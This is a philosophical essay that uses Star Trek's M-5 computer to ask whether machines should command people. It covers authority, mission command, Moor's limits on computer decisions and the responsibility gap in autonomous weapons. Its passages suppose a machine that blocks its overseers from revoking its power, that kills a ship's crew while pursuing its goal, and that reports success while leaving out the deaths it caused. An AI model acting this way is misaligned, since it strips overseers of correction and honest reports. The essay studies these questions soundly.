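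Kirk could use this condition. When he says that there are things men must do to remain men, he might mean that how to run a starship is one of the matters people should decide for themselves. But a captain's decisions mostly affect other people. If keeping Kirk in charge means six more bad decisions in every hundred, his crew will suffer for most of them, and his interest in making his own choices is a poor reason to ask them to accept that. The crew could make the argument better than he can, because if they all understood the risk and still preferred to run their own ship, they would be deciding about their own lives.

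Some cases have no clear answer. Suppose M-5 orders a sailor to stay aboard because the survey she has volunteered for is dangerous. She has a reason to stay alive and a reason to choose her own risks, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. Placani points out that Raz concedes that in such a case it may be undetermined whether the person is subject to the authority at all. Placani concludes that the sailor cannot know whether she has to obey. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it mainly affects orders about someone's own life. It gives little support to an officer who wants to choose the ship's targets himself.

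Critics complain that the theory still justifies too much. Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, thinks that Raz's limits answer Kenneth Himma's version of this complaint, but he finds more force in Scott Hershovitz's objection that the normal justification thesis gives no ground for denying legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. A flawless M-5 behind its force field would be such a dictator. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, goes further, objecting that better compliance with reasons is the wrong kind of reason for authority.

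### Whether the crew can know that the machine is better

Raz also says that "to exist authorities must be knowable", so the machine must be reliable and the people under it must be able to find out that it is. Otherwise, if they follow a good authority rather than a bad one, it is only by luck. The more important the matter, the more thoroughly they should inquire.

Starfleet was far from meeting this condition when Spock made his remark. The crew had seen M-5 choose one landing party and win one mock battle. On that evidence, anyone aboard could reasonably have refused it authority over live weapons, whatever they thought of computers as commanders. But this objection applies only while the record is short, and Spock did not say he wanted more tests.

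Kirby asks whether an authority only has to be reliable or whether people must also believe that it is. Suppose M-5 has served well for ten years and one sailor still won't believe it is reliable. If his belief is necessary, he can escape the duty to obey by being stubborn. If it isn't, M-5 has authority over a man who judges that he should ignore it, and Raz can no longer say that following an authority preserves self-reliance. Kirby finds support for both answers in Raz's work and thinks Raz has to choose. Anyone who hopes to win over people who distrust machines on principle must make the same choice.

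Placani doubts that people can know whether an authority is legitimate, as Raz's theory requires. She argues that his test gives them reason only to act as if it were legitimate, which they could do without believing that it is. This is her least convincing objection. On Raz's theory, an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people do what they have reason to do, and there is no obvious further fact for them to discover. Even if she is right, a crew with good reason to act as if M-5 were in charge has most of what it needs.

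Her objection about "right reason", Raz's phrase for what people ought to do, is better. To check whether an authority helps you do what you ought to do, you need some idea of what that is, but people disagree about it and Raz says little about how to find out. Placani adds that an order bars people from acting on their own view of the reasons, and possibly even from consulting it, so they may be unable to tell whether the order was a good one.

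This applies directly to the machine with 90 correct decisions out of 100, because somebody had to judge which ones were correct. In a minefield that is easy, since the ship either hits a mine or doesn't. But suppose the machine abandons a damaged ship to protect a convoy. A person then has to judge whether protecting the convoy was worth losing the ship, and people who distrust their own judgement enough to hand over command should not be very confident in judging that. The case for the better decider is therefore strongest where results are quick and clear. It is much weaker for decisions about what is worth losing, which are what people usually mean when they talk about a captain's judgement.

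Rost thinks the difficulty grows as the machine gets further ahead of people. Raz requires only that people can assess an authority's track record, not that they understand its reasoning, but Rost argues that a superintelligent machine might leave them unable to do even that. Whether they can assess it also depends on the subject. A beginner at chess who cannot follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still see who wins. But she could not check a policy this way if its benefits would take eighty years to appear, and a much cleverer adviser could probably convince her that it was going well.

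### Machines as officers and people as hands

Spock assumes that computers make excellent servants. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) argue that computers may be better suited to giving the orders in war. They are replying to Paul Scharre, who proposed "centaur warfighting", named after the creature with a man's head and a horse's body. In a centaur team, people provide the judgement and direct machines that provide speed and strength. Sparrow and Henschke instead expect teams like the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a man's body, with machines choosing the targets and setting the goals while people do the physical work.

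Sparrow and Henschke's reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Machines do well at tasks people find hard, such as combining data from drones, satellites and cameras to locate the enemy, but badly at things people manage without thinking, like crossing mud or picking up an awkward object. Many ships will need people to load weapons and service engines for the foreseeable future, but Sparrow and Henschke think existing or near-future AI can choose a route, control air defences and prioritise targets. Amazon's warehouses already divide the work this way.

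M-5's landing party fits this pattern because it had a geologist but no captain. Daystrom expected his machine to replace the whole crew, but on Sparrow and Henschke's account it would have replaced Kirk long before it could replace the people in the engine room. Gur opens his article with a poem by Bertolt Brecht, who tells a general that his tank's one defect is that it needs a driver. Brecht adds that man has a defect too, because he can think. A minotaur army would still need the driver but might have little need for his ability to think.

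Sparrow and Henschke describe how machines could come to command soldiers by advising them, without anyone deciding that they should. The US Army has been developing a headset that shows soldiers tactical data, and it asked companies for an AI "battlefield assistant" to go with it. If the assistant is usually right, soldiers will stop questioning it, partly out of automation bias. They may also be correct to stop, since it can draw on information from many parts of the battlefield at once. Once it performs well enough, a soldier who overrides it endangers the people beside him, so its advice will have the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this has already happened with some air defence guns, where a person must authorise each shot but is unlikely to contradict the machine.

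The moral case for minotaurs is that they would save soldiers' lives. A machine that identifies targets quickly will kill fewer of its own side and give the enemy less time to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk, and society has a similar duty to those who fight for it. If the war is just, there is also a strong reason to win it. In Raz's terms, soldiers already have reasons to survive, protect their comrades and win, and they would comply with those reasons better by following the machine. An officer who insists on his own judgement then makes the same mistake as the one who turned 90 into 84, but with people's lives at stake.

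Sparrow and Henschke take seriously the worry that a machine wouldn't care about its soldiers and might, for example, use them as cannon fodder to clear the way for a more valuable robot. They split this worry in two, much as the dilemma about missing traits would suggest. The first part is the fear that machines will waste lives, which is a doubt about their performance that a good record should eventually remove. The second is the objection that human lives should not depend on a machine's decisions at all, which would remain however well machines performed.

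They give two versions of that objection. The first comes from Immanuel Kant, who said that we must treat people as ends and never solely as means. A machine could easily treat a soldier as equipment, and it is hard to see how it could respect his capacity to choose. The second comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they are subject to someone else's arbitrary power. A machine's power may always be arbitrary in this sense, because a machine cannot take part in giving and answering reasons.

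Supporters of machine command reply that the objections to it also apply to human commanders. Soldiers agree when they enlist to let others use them for larger purposes, and they are arguably already under the arbitrary power of their superiors. A good officer tries to treat them in ways she could justify to them, but military necessity sometimes prevents it. A private whose colonel orders him to hold a bridge until he dies is not obviously freer than one who gets the same order from a machine.

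This reply works against anyone who thinks machine command would be wrong and human command is fine as it stands, but it doesn't show that the two are equally bad. A colonel can understand what she is asking of a private, and a private who survives can demand her reasons afterwards. Consent also helps the reply less than it seems to, because a soldier who enlisted to serve under people has not agreed to serve under a machine, though armies could solve that by asking new recruits. If the objections apply equally to human officers, one could conclude that armies should treat soldiers better, rather than that they should accept machine command.

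Sparrow and Henschke are not fully satisfied with their reply either, and say it is hard to avoid the sense that something would be wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths. People are valuable in a way that machines are not, and putting people under a machine's command seems to imply the opposite. Yet authority often has nothing to do with worth. A young air traffic controller can direct a plane with a president aboard, and nobody concludes that she is more valuable than the president. If there is something wrong with command by machines, it probably isn't that it implies machines matter more than people.

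They also observe that it would be odd to let machines kill people but forbid them to give people orders. Armies that want to avoid minotaurs would need much better robots for the physical work, but the software that lets a robot cope with mud and rubble might also make AI better at command. They see a clash between Kantian intuitions and the case for saving lives, and do not claim to have settled it.

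Sparrow and Henschke presume that a country's civilian leaders would set its war aims even if an AI general commanded its army, so people would still command the machine. But they give no reason why the argument should stop at generals. If soldiers should follow a machine because it chooses better targets, and a machine one day also became better at choosing which wars to fight, civilian leaders would have to justify keeping that choice to themselves by something other than ability.

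## The case that people must set the goals

One possible justification is that setting goals is a different job from working out how to reach them. A government could then let a machine run its whole army and still keep the decision to go to war. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) notes that most of us let Google Maps choose the route, but asks whether we would let our car choose the destination. On this view, a machine may decide how to reach a goal, but people must set the goal however good the machine becomes.

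### Moor's test of competence

Moor (1979) gives an early defence of this view in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*. He separates the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but only the person elected has the power to. People can also give such power to a computer, but Moor warns that they give away control when they do.

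He thought nobody knew how good computers would become, so people would have to test them on each kind of decision. The test uses the computer's record and the reasons it can give, and how much each counts depends on how clear the standard for a good decision is. Betting on horses has a clear standard, because the horse either wins or doesn't. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Grading essays has a fuzzy standard, so nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and see whether the answer makes sense.

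Moor used MYCIN as his example of a computer program that could pass the second kind of test. It recommended drugs for bacterial infections using more than 200 rules. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment, so MYCIN could not have a completely clear record. But a doctor could ask it how it had reached a conclusion, and in a preliminary evaluation experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

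MYCIN's explanations were the rules it had used. The test is harder to apply now because a program that learned from examples may give a persuasive reason that had little to do with its decision. The record is also a poor guide to military plans. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that the best available plan can fail and that a plan based on a spurious correlation can succeed.

The test also counts against people who trust computers too easily. Moor imagines a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff, when the computer only listed the employees with the least seniority.

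Moor uses the same approach against Weizenbaum, who thought of computers as outsiders to human life and said that they reach even correct verdicts on bases no human being should accept. Moor replies that an outsider may lack information and still be competent. A visiting doctor may treat the sick better than anyone in the village, and a computer that never has an infection may still know which drug will cure one. He also asks what Weizenbaum means by "bases". If he means the computer's inner workings, a difference from ours is no defect, since a machine that outdoes people will probably work differently. If he means the reasons the computer gives, those might be excellent and could even include a superb theory of justice.

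That is a good answer to Weizenbaum's "always and necessarily", but the doctor is an easy case because everyone in the village wants to survive. An outsider who sentences the village thief has to decide how much theft matters, and the villagers might reasonably want one of their own to decide that.

### Three rules that fail and one that Moor keeps

Moor next considers three rules for limiting computers and rejects them all. The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. This rule makes some sense, since a computer could competently decide which shoe you put on first, but your life would be worse if it did. But if a computer's choice of treatment would save many lives, a doctor's wish to choose is a poor reason to refuse it.

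The second rule would keep computers from making any decision that people make better. Moor answers that some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so boring or dangerous that we should accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people from doing it. This is a stronger form of Daystrom's argument, because it could justify installing M-5 even if it made slightly worse decisions than Kirk.

The third rule says that people must always be able to override the computer. Moor imagines a case in which self-driving cars lead to far fewer deaths and the accident rate rises sharply whenever people take over. In that case, locking people out of the controls would save lives.

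In each case, following the rule can have worse results than breaking it. Judging which results are worse requires a standard, and for Moor that standard is our basic goals and values, such as human life and happiness, less suffering, and truth. He concludes that computers should never decide what these are or how to rank them. By definition, he says, there are no further goals by which to evaluate them. And since we want computers to work for our ends, we want to stop them from promoting their own welfare at our expense.

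The first of those reasons shows why the case for the better decider doesn't extend to ultimate goals. We need a standard to call M-5 better than Kirk at something, and no standard stands above the ultimate goals. Even if some goals really are better than others, as many philosophers believe, neither M-5 nor Kirk could build up a record of choosing the better ones that a sceptic would have to accept. The argument removes the machine's claim to choose our goals without giving people one, so Moor has to rely on his second reason, which he treats as too obvious to need much defence.

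### What makes a good subordinate

Armies that use mission command already divide decisions in roughly this way. Superiors state their intentions, and subordinates choose the method. In the Australian version, described in The Forge's *Mission Command Unfinished Business*, superiors also state resources and constraints. The idea came from Germany. Small Wars Journal quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's instructions of 1869: "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be." In its 2012 doctrine, the U.S. Army asked subordinates for "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent".

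This gives Spock's "excellent and efficient servants" a more precise meaning. A good subordinate adopts the superior's purpose, stays within the constraints, and chooses the method well. That can involve more than following orders. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to hold a bridge to keep the enemy from crossing the river, and the enemy starts wading across a mile upstream. If he stays at the bridge, he obeys the order but does nothing to stop the crossing. In the German tradition, he could leave the bridge without waiting for permission.

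Armies can let a lieutenant exceed his orders when he thinks their purpose requires it, because he shares years of training with his colonel and knows what she would never accept. A machine that does the same is more worrying. M-5 kills several hundred people while pursuing Daystrom's own purpose of saving lives.

The parallel also gives Spock's position only limited support, because M-5 could be a good subordinate to Starfleet and still be his commanding officer. If people only have to set the goals, they are needed only at the top, and everyone below them could take orders from a machine.

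### Cheap predictions and the value of judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that AI will make people more important in war, using reasoning they set out in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). By prediction they mean filling in missing information, and by judgement they mean deciding how much each outcome matters, which is a narrower sense of judgement than Smith's or Weizenbaum's. In their example, reported in Georgia Tech's *Lindsay Co-authors Article on AI, Warfare*, a machine can predict rain, but a person must decide whether the risk of getting wet matters. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter, and Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly expect demand for judgement to rise as AI makes prediction easier.

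In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model this as a choice between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a captain can take the long way round, worth 0, or go through a strait. In clear weather the strait is worth 10. In fog, which is as likely as clear weather, she will probably damage a ship, and she hasn't yet thought about how much that matters. The strait might then be worth 4 or −6 to her, and she thinks the two equally likely.

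Without a forecast, thinking about the damage fog could do gains her nothing. Whatever she concluded, the strait's average value would be either 7 or 2, and she should take it because both are higher than the 0 she gets by avoiding it. With a perfect forecast, she knows when she faces fog, and the strait is then worth either 4 or −6. If she doesn't think through which it is, she should avoid the strait in fog, and her average result is 5. Thinking it through raises the average to 6, so the forecast has made her judgement useful.

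I invented my numbers, but the effect is general as long as judgement is not too difficult. Beyond that point, Agrawal and colleagues find, prediction and judgement no longer support each other. This is a problem for the military version of the argument, since Goldfarb and Lindsay say that judgement in war is notoriously difficult.

They expect machines to do best where data is plentiful and people can define the goal in advance, as in logistics. They expect people to have the advantage where data is sparse and the goal is hard to define, as in strategy and command. If the goal is clear but the data is poor, a machine may efficiently attack the wrong target. When the data is good but the goal is hard to define, someone, perhaps a corporal on the spot, has to judge each prediction as it arrives. An enemy can make the goal harder to define, for example by presenting morally fraught targets.

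All this shows that judgement will be valuable, but not that people must supply it. The more valuable judgement becomes, the more reason people will have to automate it. In Georgia Tech's account, Lindsay himself wonders when judgement will be automated, or whether parts of it cannot be.

### One order and three plans

Suppose an admiral orders M-5 to protect a convoy that is taking medicine to a colony. The colony's supply will run out in three days. M-5 finds three plans, with these invented figures:

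| Plan | Arrival | Danger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the strait | Day 2 | 1 in 10 chance of losing a freighter with 20 aboard | 2 |
| The long way round | Day 6 | Almost none to the convoy, but 3 patients die waiting | 3 |
| Through the strait behind a decoy escort | Day 3 | 1 in 4 chance of losing the escort and its crew of 8 | 2 |

If M-5 takes the order literally, the long way round protects the convoy best, but three patients die so that the sailors can avoid a risk. The other two plans have the same expected number of deaths. To choose between them, M-5 must decide whether a small chance of losing twenty people is worse than a larger chance of losing eight. It must also decide whether the escort's crew, who signed up to fight, should take on danger for the freighters' crews, and how much a spare day is worth in case something else goes wrong.

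Any plan M-5 picks will rank some people's lives and risks against others', though the admiral thought she was choosing the end and leaving M-5 only the means. This is a problem for Moor, who reserved for people both our values and the priorities among them. He thought this would hardly limit computers, since our basic goals stay fairly constant. But even if they do, almost every order raises the question of priorities again.

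She could add an instruction to minimise deaths, but two of the plans would still tie, and with the next convoy she will face a question she hasn't thought of. M-5 could instead show her the three plans and let her choose, which is better when there is time. But M-5 will already have discarded thousands of other plans, perhaps including one that abandons the slowest freighter. The philosopher Alex John London, in a talk announced as *From Automation to Autonomy and the Ubiquity of Moral Decision Making* (2018), argued that in an important sense all decisions are moral decisions. He mentioned values that filter choices and values that act as utilities, or scores. M-5 needs both kinds before it can show the admiral any plans.

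In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) makes a general objection to Moor's view that people should keep the choice of values and goals away from computers. She suggests that they cannot, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The convoy example supports her objection, and vaguer goals would support it even more. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, whose argument *Fully Autonomous AI* discusses, holds that a goal like "serve humanity" provides no completely objective measure of success.

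Her objection rules out a clean division of labour, but a machine that has to weigh values need not have the final say on them. If the admiral learns that M-5 used the escort as a decoy, she can forbid it to do so again, and a good subordinate would apply the lesson to similar cases. So people can still set the goals in a weaker sense, if they can revise any priority the machine has settled and the machine must accept the revision. Kuflik defends a similar view in *Computers in control*. He thinks people can reasonably defer to a more expert computer but must keep "background-oversight", which means periodically reviewing whether it is doing what they authorised and revoking its authority if necessary.

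By the time the admiral revises M-5's priorities, though, the escort's crew may already be dead, and she can only correct priorities that she notices. If M-5 reports that the convoy arrived safely and leaves out the patients, she will probably approve of what it did. According to a review in the Church Times (2024), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that people must make the final decision whenever it is significant and affects the vulnerable. This stricter rule would protect the patients, provided the admiral can decide before the convoy reaches the strait.

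### Knowing your goals and owning them

The admiral might say that her priorities should prevail over M-5's because she knows better than any machine what she and her service care about. That may be true for now, but people are often wrong about their own values. She may insist that she would never use a decoy, and then approve of one when she reads how it went. Suppose M-5 has studied every decision of her career and can predict what she will endorse on reflection better than she can. If her authority rests on knowing her values, she should let M-5 set her priorities for the same reason she lets it set the course.

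She could say instead that the priorities are hers to set. If a pollster had correctly predicted every election for forty years, nobody would cancel the next one and install whoever the pollster named, because the votes decide the winner. If goals get their authority from people choosing them, a machine that predicts the choice perfectly still hasn't made it for them. Kuflik gives humbler examples of things to do yourself even if a computer would do them more reliably, such as choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword.

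A crossword is a private matter, but the lives at risk in the strait are not the admiral's. If people should set goals because the goals are theirs, the patients and the sailors have a better claim to set them than she does. She can only act for them, with whatever authority they or their government have given her. This does give civilian leaders a reason other than ability to keep the choice of wars, since the citizens who will bear the consequences gave them that choice.

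It gives Kirk much less, because if Starfleet properly set the priorities and told M-5 to apply them, he could not complain that the goals were his to set. The members of Starfleet might even agree to let M-5 set the priorities. On Kuflik's view, they would have to keep the authority to take that power back, and they would need a way to use that authority that M-5 could not block with a force field.

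## The case that a commander must be able to answer for decisions

A page reportedly from a 1979 internal IBM training course states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The evidence for the date and the link to IBM is thin, because both rest on one person's account. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes a Twitter user first posted the image online in February 2017. Someone had found the page among a father's work documents, and the user says a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist could not find a copy, though branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives.

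The argument for keeping computers out of management because they can't be accountable needs a further premise, that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. A coin can't be accountable either, but a referee may toss one to decide which team kicks off, because the referee answers for using it. If it is enough that somebody answers, a computer could command as long as a person answered for its decisions.

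It also isn't obvious why a superior machine should need anyone to answer for it. Officers who expect an inquiry probably take more care, but a superior machine already decides better than they do. So people who make accountability a condition of command have to show that commanders owe others an answer for their decisions, not just that expecting an inquiry improves those decisions.

### Whom to try for a machine's war crime

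In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. We usually hold the maker or the user of a machine responsible for what it does, because they control it. If a lorry's brakes fail, we blame the maker for fitting bad ones or the owner for neglecting them, and if neither did so, we call it an accident. Matthias argued that machines that go on learning in use don't fit this pattern. Their behaviour depends on what they have encountered since they left the factory, so neither the maker nor the user can foresee or control it well enough to take responsibility for it.

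Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft is working properly, and the AI bombs them deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when an AI does it.

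Sparrow starts with the programmer. If she was careless, she is to blame. But she may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and then the army accepted that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that she neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming her for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

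Armed forces prefer to blame the commanding officer who deployed the weapon. An officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. Sparrow allows the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies want "smart" weapons for their ability to choose targets well, and the comparison doesn't fit a machine that really chooses, because its orders influence what it does without determining it. The more the machine chooses for itself, the more the officer takes the blame for decisions she didn't control.

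The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make the culprit suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved us, so that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it later proved innocent. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever be able to suffer in this way. If one could, it would be a person, and sending it to war would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers.

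Child soldiers pose a similar problem. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his commander doesn't control, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment for them. Sparrow expects the same to be true of autonomous weapons for the foreseeable future. An army that uses them can either hold nobody responsible for the deaths they cause, which wrongs the victims, or unfairly punish an officer for what she couldn't control.

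Sparrow believes that armies owe this answer even to their enemies. He thinks someone must be able to take responsibility for the decision to kill them, as a minimum of respect. Otherwise, he says, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that courts can't prosecute war crimes if they can't identify a culprit. He accepts that any war will include accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

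He thinks having a person approve every shot would avoid the problem only for a while. Battles are getting too fast for that, and the enemy can jam the link between the machine and its supervisor. Even a pilot who fires the missile himself may depend on a computer that labels each aircraft as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

### The dead of the *Excalibur*

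When M-5 kills the crew of the *Excalibur*, the same candidates for blame are available. Daystrom is easier to blame than Sparrow's programmer, because he kept quiet about the engrams until the tests had gone wrong and explained away each warning sign. That looks like negligence or worse. But if he had told Starfleet about the engrams at the start, tested M-5 for years and found nothing wrong, he could fairly say that Starfleet knew everything he knew.

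Kirk was the ship's captain, but he had orders to let M-5 run the ship and could not take back control. Blaming him would be unfair in the way Sparrow describes. The officers who ordered the experiment have more to answer for, because they could have tested M-5 on a ship without live weapons.

M-5 comes closer to answering for its decisions than Sparrow expects of a machine, because it carries out its own death sentence. By Sparrow's test, this was punishment only if M-5 suffered. If it did, Starfleet had built something like a person, and nobody aboard mourns it. If M-5 merely applied a rule that murder means death, it just switched itself off, and the families of the dead can question only Daystrom and Starfleet.

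Since they can question both, the episode is a poor example of a responsibility gap. A gap becomes more likely as the machine gets better, so this objection to M-5 grows stronger as its record improves, while most others weaken. An admiral who gives live weapons to a computer with hardly any record is reckless. But if a machine has lost fewer ships than any captain for twenty years, a careful admiral might well put it in command. When it eventually destroys a friendly ship, perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

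### Whether anybody is missing

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that a harm without a culprit is not enough to create one. It must also be fitting to hold someone to account for the harm, and there must be nobody who deserves as much blame as the harm calls for.

Suppose human crews fire on friendly ships in 5 of every 1,000 exercises and a machine does so in 1 (both figures are invented). An admiral who knows this chooses the machine. If it then fires on a friendly ship, she has done nothing wrong, and it is unclear that anybody deserves blame. Similarly, a surgeon who picks the safer of two operations owes the family an explanation if the patient dies, but nobody assumes that someone must be to blame.

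This reply works well for mistakes, but Sparrow's aircraft bombs the prisoners knowingly, which looks like a crime rather than bad luck. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of such a weapon is incoherent. If the machine really makes decisions, it should be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the only decisions to judge are those of the people who built and used it. But making decisions doesn't seem to be enough to make someone fully responsible. Child soldiers really make decisions, and we still don't hold them fully responsible.

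Johannes Himmelreich defended blaming the commander in a 2019 article. He rejected the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, and suggested that superiors can be responsible simply because they are in command. A colonel doesn't determine everything her lieutenants do either, but if a village would burn under one of her orders and survive under another, she has a good deal of control over whether it burns. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, spreads responsibility across the whole chain of command. The admiral who approved the machine, the staff who wrote its rules for opening fire and the captain who sent it into a crowded strait could each answer for their own part.

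Under both replies there are people to question, and they will often deserve blame. But when a lieutenant burns a village against orders, much of the blame is his. If a machine burns it instead, the colonel's share of the blame doesn't automatically grow to include what would have been the lieutenant's. Spreading responsibility along the chain doesn't help if everyone in it acted reasonably, because then none of them is to blame.

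Daniel Tigard, who also denies that there is a gap, sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of things. People often demand explanations, restrict someone's powers or insist on changes without first working out how much anyone deserves to suffer. They could do much of this with M-5 by reading its logs, taking away its weapons and retraining it. That might be enough for an accident investigator, but a widow might also want somebody to be sorry.

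### Agreeing in advance to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer could fill the gap by accepting a prestigious post and agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, even if she had no other connection with it. Under this proposal, Kirk could keep a captain's prestige while M-5 ran the ship, but he might have to stand trial for what it did.

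The agreement removes much of the unfairness, provided the officer is free to refuse the post. It gives the families a definite person to question and gives that person a strong motive to inspect the machine before signing. But consent can't make her guilty. If a friend volunteers to serve a murderer's prison sentence, the murderer is still the guilty one. She can, however, take on in advance the duty to explain, to compensate the victims and to resign. Government ministers sometimes do this when they resign over failures they could not have prevented.

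The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a much worse arrangement, which she calls a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take manual control of an aircraft that mostly flew itself. They reacted wrongly, but it is easy to focus on their errors and overlook how automation had made them more likely.

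Kirk almost ends up in this position when Wesley blames him for M-5's attack.

Champagne and Tonkens have in mind someone in a desirable post. An organisation might find it cheaper to make a junior operator answer for the machine's decisions, though that person has no prestige and no power to reject a bad machine. Whether the bargain is fair depends on who agrees to it and what they can do about the machine afterwards.

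### Welcoming the gap, or letting the machine answer

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) presents Sparrow's argument as the classic statement of the problem. Five years later Danaher argued that some gaps are worth having. Some choices are tragic because moral considerations conflict and nobody can satisfy them all. People who face such choices may deceive themselves about what they are doing, push the choice onto someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. If a machine chooses, nobody has to live with having chosen, and a captain who would otherwise have to seal a hatch on three of her crew might be grateful.

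This covers only part of a commander's work. Destroying the *Excalibur* was not a tragic choice, and the crew's families would not want to hear that nobody was to blame. Even in the hatch case, someone has to decide in advance how the machine should weigh three lives against forty. That person will never see the three, and might decide more carefully if she expected to answer for their deaths.

The philosopher Christian List suggests that machines might answer for their decisions as companies do. Courts cannot imprison a company or make it suffer, but they fine it, make it compensate its victims and sometimes dissolve it. List thinks an organised group can be responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can understand and judge what is at stake, and controls what it does. A machine might one day meet the same conditions. His comparison challenges Sparrow's demand that the culprit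 must suffer, because we seem to hold companies responsible even though they don't suffer.

Companies have money that a court can take, directors whom it can question and owners who lose when the company loses. M-5 has none of these. A government could set up a fund to pay M-5's victims, but then whoever paid into the fund would be answering for M-5. List allows for this. He would let regulators permit autonomous machines in high-stakes settings only if the machines function as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take on the liability. Because it is so hard to tell whether a machine really makes moral judgements, regulators would have to rely mostly on the liability arrangement for now.

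### How the law ties command to a person

Courts have long had to decide when a commander answers for what others do. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities his troops committed in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from many of his units, and critics still complain that the Americans hanged him for crimes he could not have prevented.

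The modern rule is more carefully defined. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, sets two conditions for holding a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control. She must have known about the crimes, or had reason in the circumstances to know, and she must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

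A commander can therefore be guilty without having made the criminal decision, because she answers for her own failure to control the people who made it. The article assumes that the subordinates committed crimes, so it may not cover the supervisor of a machine, even though its rule seems to suit that role. The court tries only human beings, and the crimes it tries normally require intent and knowledge. If M-5 can't have a guilty mind, on a natural reading there was no crime for Kirk to prevent, and he could have done nothing without breaking this rule. Governments could fix that by making it an offence to fail to control a machine. Kirk would still be innocent, since he did everything he could.

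The law on warships more directly requires a named person in command. Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry their marks and have a crew under military discipline. Its commander must be an officer whom the government has commissioned and whose name appears on an official list. Much of this comes from 1907 rules on converting merchant ships into warships. States then worried about private vessels making war on their own account, and a named officer showed that a government was responsible for the ship.

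Daystrom's ideal starship, with no captain and no crew, would not meet this definition, so it might lose a warship's privileges, including immunity from other states' jurisdiction. But the article does not require the officer to be aboard or to choose the targets, and lawyers disagree about whether an officer on shore would be enough.

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships. The code, which exempts warships, took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

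The final text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), allows an "agent", which can be a human or a computer, to make decisions. But every ship should have a human master (captain) who is responsible for its safe operation "regardless of the mode of operation". The master may work from a control centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at a time. When command passes to or within a control centre, the new master should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking responsibility.

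The code also gives the master some means of answering for decisions. The master should receive alerts at all times, be able to intervene when necessary, and keep "overriding authority". The ship's systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct what happened, including any automated decisions. Software should also be traceable to the firms that developed, deployed or operated it. This evidence may show that the fault lay elsewhere, which gives the master some protection against becoming a moral crumple zone.

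Under one demanding provision, however, the crew and remote operators in charge should "always be able and prepared" to take over from the software without risk to the task. If they can't, the master will be answerable for a ship that nobody controls.

### Where the UN talks on weapons stand

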